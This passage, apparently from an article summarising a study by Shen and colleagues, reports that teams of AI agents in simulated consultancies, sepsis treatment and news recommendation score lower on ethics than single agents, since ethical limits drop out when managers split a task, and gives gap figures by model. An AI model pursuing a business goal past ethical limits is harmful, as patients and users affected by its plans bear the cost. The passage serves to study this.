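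Unlike the voters in a majority cycle, the agents shared a business goal, and each part of the work still contributed to it after the managers had divided the task. An ethical limit is easier to lose when a task is divided, because it often applies to the whole plan and may not appear in the instructions for any one part. The organisation therefore pushed harder towards the business goal than one agent did, although none of its members had instructions to behave unethically.

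Teams had lower ethics scores than single agents. The gap was similar across 90 consultancies with different structures, sizes and roles, but varied a lot by model. The table shows the gap, with scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy plans | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Treating sepsis | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| Recommending news | 0.142 | 0.142 |

With the newer model, the gap nearly disappeared in two kinds of task. In the news task, single agents and teams both behaved more ethically, by the same amount, so the gap remained.

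Shen and colleagues did not find the same overall gap with two OpenAI models, but the reasons are only partly reassuring. GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores both alone and in teams. GPT-5-mini's teams were much less effective than its single agents because the agents had trouble following basic instructions, such as the format for sending an email.
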